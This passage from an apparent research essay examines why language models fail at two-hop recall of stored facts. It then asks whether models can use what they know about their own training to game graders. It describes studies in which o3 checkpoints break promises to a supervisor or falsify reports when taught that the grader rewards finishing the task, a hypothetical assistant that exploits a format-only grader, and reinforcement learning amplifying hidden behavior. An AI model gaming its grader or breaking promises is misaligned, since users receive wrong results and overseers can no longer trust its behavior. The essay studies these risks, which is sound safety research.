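| Unpracticed upper layers | Little help | Little help without practice | Helps if it has more combinations per fact | Helps if it adds practice | Natural two-hop accuracy up from 9.7% to 60%; two invented facts still at chance in GPT-4o |
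| Context-bound representation | Little help | May hurt | Helps if wordings and roles vary | Helps if it gives an entity one representation | Wording hardly matters in 13 models; rare facts still harder to recall |

The entry on relative depth comes from the failed queries in *Hopping Too Late*. In those queries, the bridge entity first appeared about 37% of the way up the layers, on average, in both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, though two models are too few to establish a rule. The larger model has more layers left above that point, but the extra layers don't help if its stored facts are also spread over proportionally more layers.

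In an earlier test of Llama 2 models, the signal for the first hop grew with model size but the signal for the second didn't. This fits the explanation based on practice, because recognizing "the performer of Imagine" as Lennon helps predict all kinds of text about him, while looking up his spouse from an internal vector helps far less often.

The table's main weakness is that almost none of its findings isolate the effect of a single column. The four sizes of GPT-3 come close, since each learned the same invented facts. So do the models in part 4.2, which saw the same text at every size. Among these, the 8B transformers did better than the 3B ones on the two-hop question without any additional text. But the 8B models had wider layers and more of them (32 instead of 26), so even this comparison can't separate the effect of parameter count from that of depth.

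### Depth, coverage or a general skill

Three changes could explain why newer models combine facts better. They may have more layers in which to do so. Their training text may state more facts in both directions and combine more of them. Or they may have learned a general skill of using one retrieved result to find the next, which would also work for facts they have never combined.

Added layers are the least likely reason that some of these failures shrink in larger models. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) reports that leading models still have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. This isn't certain, because developers don't publish the layer counts of models such as Gemini 3 Pro. Filler also improves results without adding layers, which shows that many failures happen in networks that are already deep enough.

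However, a model may come to use more of the layers it has. Vegesna and Dahal call the number of layers that actually influence a prediction its computational depth. As a rough measure, they apply the logit lens at every layer $\ell$ and compare the resulting prediction $q_\ell$ with the final one, $p$. After the layer where the two differ most, they look for the first layer at which

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) \le \varepsilon$$

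where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two predictions are and $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold. The later this layer comes, the more of the network the model is using. A comparison of this measure in older and newer models on the same two-hop queries would be informative.

Looping would also add depth without adding layers. A TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as using "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) treats the model's architecture as rumor. If the story is right, Astra's jump in mathematics may be weak evidence of what ordinary transformers gain from size. Looping can't explain the earlier progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4 unless those models also had undisclosed loops.

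Coverage is harder to assess. Training text can't have contained many of the odd combinations in the January 2026 questions, so the models didn't memorize the answers. But the text may have given them plenty of practice with the second hop. Tables, quizzes and textbooks often refer to an element by its number or a state by when it joined the union, and newer models have probably seen more such text. When the experimenter restricted the two-hop questions to better-known kinds of fact, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, which suggests that coverage matters, but Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. The experimenter tentatively attributes this drop to Gemini being unusually good at recalling award winners, which the easier set left out.

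The evidence for a general skill comes mainly from tasks that don't depend on stored facts. Large models can now chain facts in the prompt almost perfectly, which the 8B models in part 4.2 mostly could not do, and they have also improved at unaided mathematics. Better coverage of particular facts wouldn't produce either change. But a model with this skill can still fail to apply it to stored knowledge. The models in *ImplicitHop* combined facts from the prompt far more reliably than facts they knew from memory.

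So the public evidence makes added layers an unlikely explanation for most of the progress, but it can't show whether the cause is better coverage or a better general skill at answering questions about stored facts. Tests with invented facts could distinguish the two. If the skill has improved, a new model should be able to combine two facts it learned separately in fine-tuning about people who appear nowhere else in its training data. If coverage is responsible, the model should still fail, as GPT-4o did in such a test by Balesni and colleagues in 2024.

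## Do these mechanisms apply to what a model knows about its own training?

AI companies train models partly by grading their answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. A model can earn high grades by doing what its developer wants, or by working out what the grader rewards and aiming for that. Nobody can tell from the answers which of these a model is doing until what the grader rewards differs from what the developer wants. AI safety researchers worry that a model aiming for what the grader rewards might pass every safety test and then behave differently when it detects no grader.

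A model can game its training like this only if it connects facts about the training to its present situation and acts on them. It learned many of these facts from papers, news articles and code in its training text, so they are parametric knowledge, and it may fail to use them just as it fails to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

Some people expect that what a model knows about its own training won't affect its behavior. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that situational awareness is very unlikely to arise in pretraining. A model has situational awareness if it knows that it is a model and can recognize whether it is in training, in testing or in use. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write about AI, which doesn't obviously require it to apply that text to itself.

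*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) illustrates the difference with an imaginary Brad Pitt who has lost his memory. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication, but he won't look for it until he realizes he might be Brad Pitt.

### From a fact about training to a change in behavior

Suppose an invented company, Corvane, makes an assistant called Tern. Tern's training text includes articles reporting that Corvane's graders reward only the format of an answer. A user asks Tern to put the results of 12 medical studies in a table. To exploit the graders by producing a neat table without checking the numbers, Tern would have to:

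1. get from "Tern" to "Corvane"
2. get from "Corvane" to "graders reward only format"
3. connect this rule with the table it is about to write
4. put a high score above the user's need for correct numbers.

The last step depends on what training has taught the model to pursue. The others depend on access to knowledge, and each can fail. If the training text contains only sentences like "Corvane released Tern", the reversal curse may block the step from Tern to Corvane. If the prompt mentions only Tern, Corvane is an unnamed bridge entity, so the model has to look up the grading rule from an internal vector and may fail. The model may also be unable to get from Corvane to the rule because the articles put the rule before the name, as in "Format is all that counts at Corvane". Finally, the model learned the rule from articles about AI companies, so it may not recall the rule when a request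 is about medical studies.

Naming the developer in the prompt removes some of these breaks, and so does letting the model reason in writing:

| Break | Prompt names Corvane | Model reasons in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Training text has only "Corvane released Tern" | Disappears | Remains, unless the model guesses "Corvane" and checks it |
| Corvane is an unnamed bridge entity | Disappears | Disappears once the model writes "Corvane" |
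| Training text puts the rule before "Corvane" | Remains | Mostly remains |
| The task doesn't bring up the rule | Becomes less likely | Becomes less likely if the model starts to think about grading |

For real companies, the step from the model to its developer is probably the easiest, because training text often mentions ChatGPT and OpenAI together, in both orders, and developers reward chatbots for accurate statements about themselves. Details of how a company grades its models are less likely to reach the model's behavior, because far fewer documents describe them.

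### Chatbots known only from descriptions

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a description alone can change what a model does. They invented seven chatbots, each with a simple task, and fine-tuned models on descriptions of them, but included no examples of these seven at work. One chatbot, Pangolin, answers in German. The researchers named Pangolin in the prompt, asked a question in English, and checked whether the model answered in German without first reasoning in writing.

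After training on 300 copies of each chatbot's description, the largest GPT-3 model performed the right task at most 6% of the time. It had scored 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise. With 300 different wordings of each description, it scored 17%. Varied wording also made facts usable outside their original text in the experiments with invented biographies.

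Adding examples of three other chatbots' tasks raised the score to 37% with one type of prompt, but results varied widely by task. The model succeeded every time at repeating a fixed phrase, about 70% of the time at giving the opposite of an adjective, and never at answering in German. Models were also better at recalling a description than at acting on it. With enough data, even the smallest GPT-3 model could recall the tasks in response to new prompts, but it was much worse at performing them.

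A harder version matches the first two steps in the Tern example. The prompt identified the assistant only by its maker, a company called Latent, so the model had to get from Latent to Pangolin and from Pangolin to German. No training document mentioned both the company and the task. The best model scored 9%, and most GPT-3 scores were close to zero on every task except answering in German. But with one prompt, GPT-3 models answered most of the German questions correctly, which Berglund and colleagues think can only be explained if the models combined the two documents.

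The team noticed the reversal curse during this project. *The Reversal Curse* later reported an experiment with reversed instructions, in which the order of a sentence determined whether a rule changed the model's behavior at all. This result is directly relevant to the Tern example.

### Teaching o3 what its grader rewards

The most direct test on a commercial model lineage comes from Apollo Research and OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints (saved versions) from a run in which OpenAI trained o3 by reinforcement learning to be more capable, without safety training. They fine-tuned them on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented certain claims about OpenAI's grader as true. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how models respond,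 so the checkpoints had no behavior to imitate.

Teaching a single fact would have been hard to interpret. A model that learns that the grader rewards a certain coding style might adopt it because it infers that users like it too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each checkpoint. One copy learned that the grader $G$ rewards feature $f$ while another party $D$, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy's output has the feature, the measure is

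$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

For harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, the average gap in the grader's favor across 14 coding tests grew during training. Gaps between the other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) changed comparatively little.

The researchers then set honesty against finishing the task. In this test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

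| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about this often before seeing any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore changed little, while learning that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped the model from breaking its promise. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because all of them drew attention to honesty. In a test where the model could falsify reports, the gap between the two sets was also small for the early checkpoint and much larger for the late one.

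These results show that facts learned only from documents can change behavior. But the conditions were favorable, because the documents described situations similar to the test, OpenAI is a familiar bridge entity for its own models, and the checkpoints could reason in writing. In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late checkpoint wrote out the leadership's view on broken promises, apparently mistaking its memory of a document for part of the prompt. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests on the code, made the promise and broke it. Every version of the test allowed written reasoning, so the results don't show that the checkpoints could connect these facts within one forward pass.

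The same documents affected two other models very differently on short Python tasks. The average gap in favor of the grader was 33 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only 2 points in Kimi K2.5, which comes from another company. Perhaps Kimi didn't apply facts about OpenAI's grader to its own situation. But the models differ in many other ways, and Højmark and colleagues warn against comparing them directly.

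### Facts that do not come up

In early experiments, the models could answer direct questions about the documents but often didn't recall the facts during a task. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, call this a saliency problem. One remedy was to make the documents more like the test. For example, if the test involves rewriting TypeScript code, a general document about what EU regulators prefer may have no effect, while one about rewriting TypeScript code under EU rules may work. Putting the test prompts at the start of the documents improved recall most, but it made some models much worse chat assistants. If the facts are context-bound, we would expect recall to improve as the documents become more like the test.

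The problem persisted in the final experiments. On the test with the promise, Kimi K2.5 mentioned what it had learned about error handling in only about 1% of its chains of thought. It almost never used the error-handling style described in the documents, regardless of which party they had linked to that style.

Better access could also explain part of the trend in o3. All the checkpoints answered direct questions about the grader accurately, but later ones mentioned facts about it more often while working. On ten of the coding tests, these facts appeared in about 1% of the early checkpoint's longest chains of thought and 11% of the late one's. The late checkpoint might therefore follow the grader more often because it recalls the grader more often, not because it gives the grader's preferences more weight.

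To check this, Højmark and colleagues looked only at answers whose chain of thought recalled the facts correctly. Among these, the average gap in favor of the grader still very probably grew (probability at least 99.7% for each opposing party). But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten tests, and none on several. The analysis also covered coding style, not broken promises. Better recall therefore probably doesn't explain the whole trend, but it may explain some of it.

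When the prompt stated the grader's preference, both o3 checkpoints sided with the grader in every version of the test. But they often ignored the stated preferences unless the prompt also told them to consider what each party wants. Evidently, a model can fail to use a fact even when it doesn't have to recall it.

The prompt version also didn't show the increase from the early to the late checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the late checkpoint more often treated the stated conflict as a test. They call this metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. When a model has learned the facts from documents instead, the prompt doesn't contain this hint of a test. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) likewise found that telling models in the prompt that nobody was monitoring affected their behavior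 more after training on documents that supported the claim.

### How much protection does unreliable recall give?

Wheaton's argument concerns pretraining, so none of this refutes it. The o3 checkpoints had been through extensive reinforcement learning, and the documents gave them far more text about one grading rule than ordinary training data probably would. A model trained on only a few articles about its grader may never recall them during a task. It may also exploit the grader on one task but not on the next, depending on how the request is worded.

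The missing second hop is a less dependable obstacle, since recent models are much better at combining natural facts without writing out the steps. Owain Evans points out in his talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* that a model could already have combined the facts during training, so that it only has to retrieve the conclusion during the task. If Tern's training text states that Tern's graders reward only format, Tern doesn't need the step through Corvane.

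Reinforcement learning can also turn occasional recall into consistent behavior. Berglund and colleagues showed this in a small experiment with LLaMA-7B, which had learned about the chatbots from varied descriptions and from examples of other chatbots' tasks. They asked it to write film reviews as Pangolin and gave each review $y$ the reward

$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{is\_german}(y)$$

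where sentiment is between 0 and 1, and the last term is 1 for a review in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. A control model had the same training without the descriptions of Pangolin.

A simplified calculation shows why a little recall can be enough. If the model writes in German with probability $q$, and German earns 10 points more than English, then the average push toward German in each training step is proportional to

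$$10\,q\,(1-q)$$

The push is zero if the model never writes in German. At $q = 1\%$ it is about 0.1. This is small, but it raises $q$, which makes the next push larger. At $q = 50\%$ the push is 2.5.

The control model never found the bonus and ended with an average reward of about 0.95. The model trained on text about Pangolin wrote 88% of its reviews in German after 500 training steps and reached an average reward of 9.16. By then it no longer needed to recall the description, and it tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.
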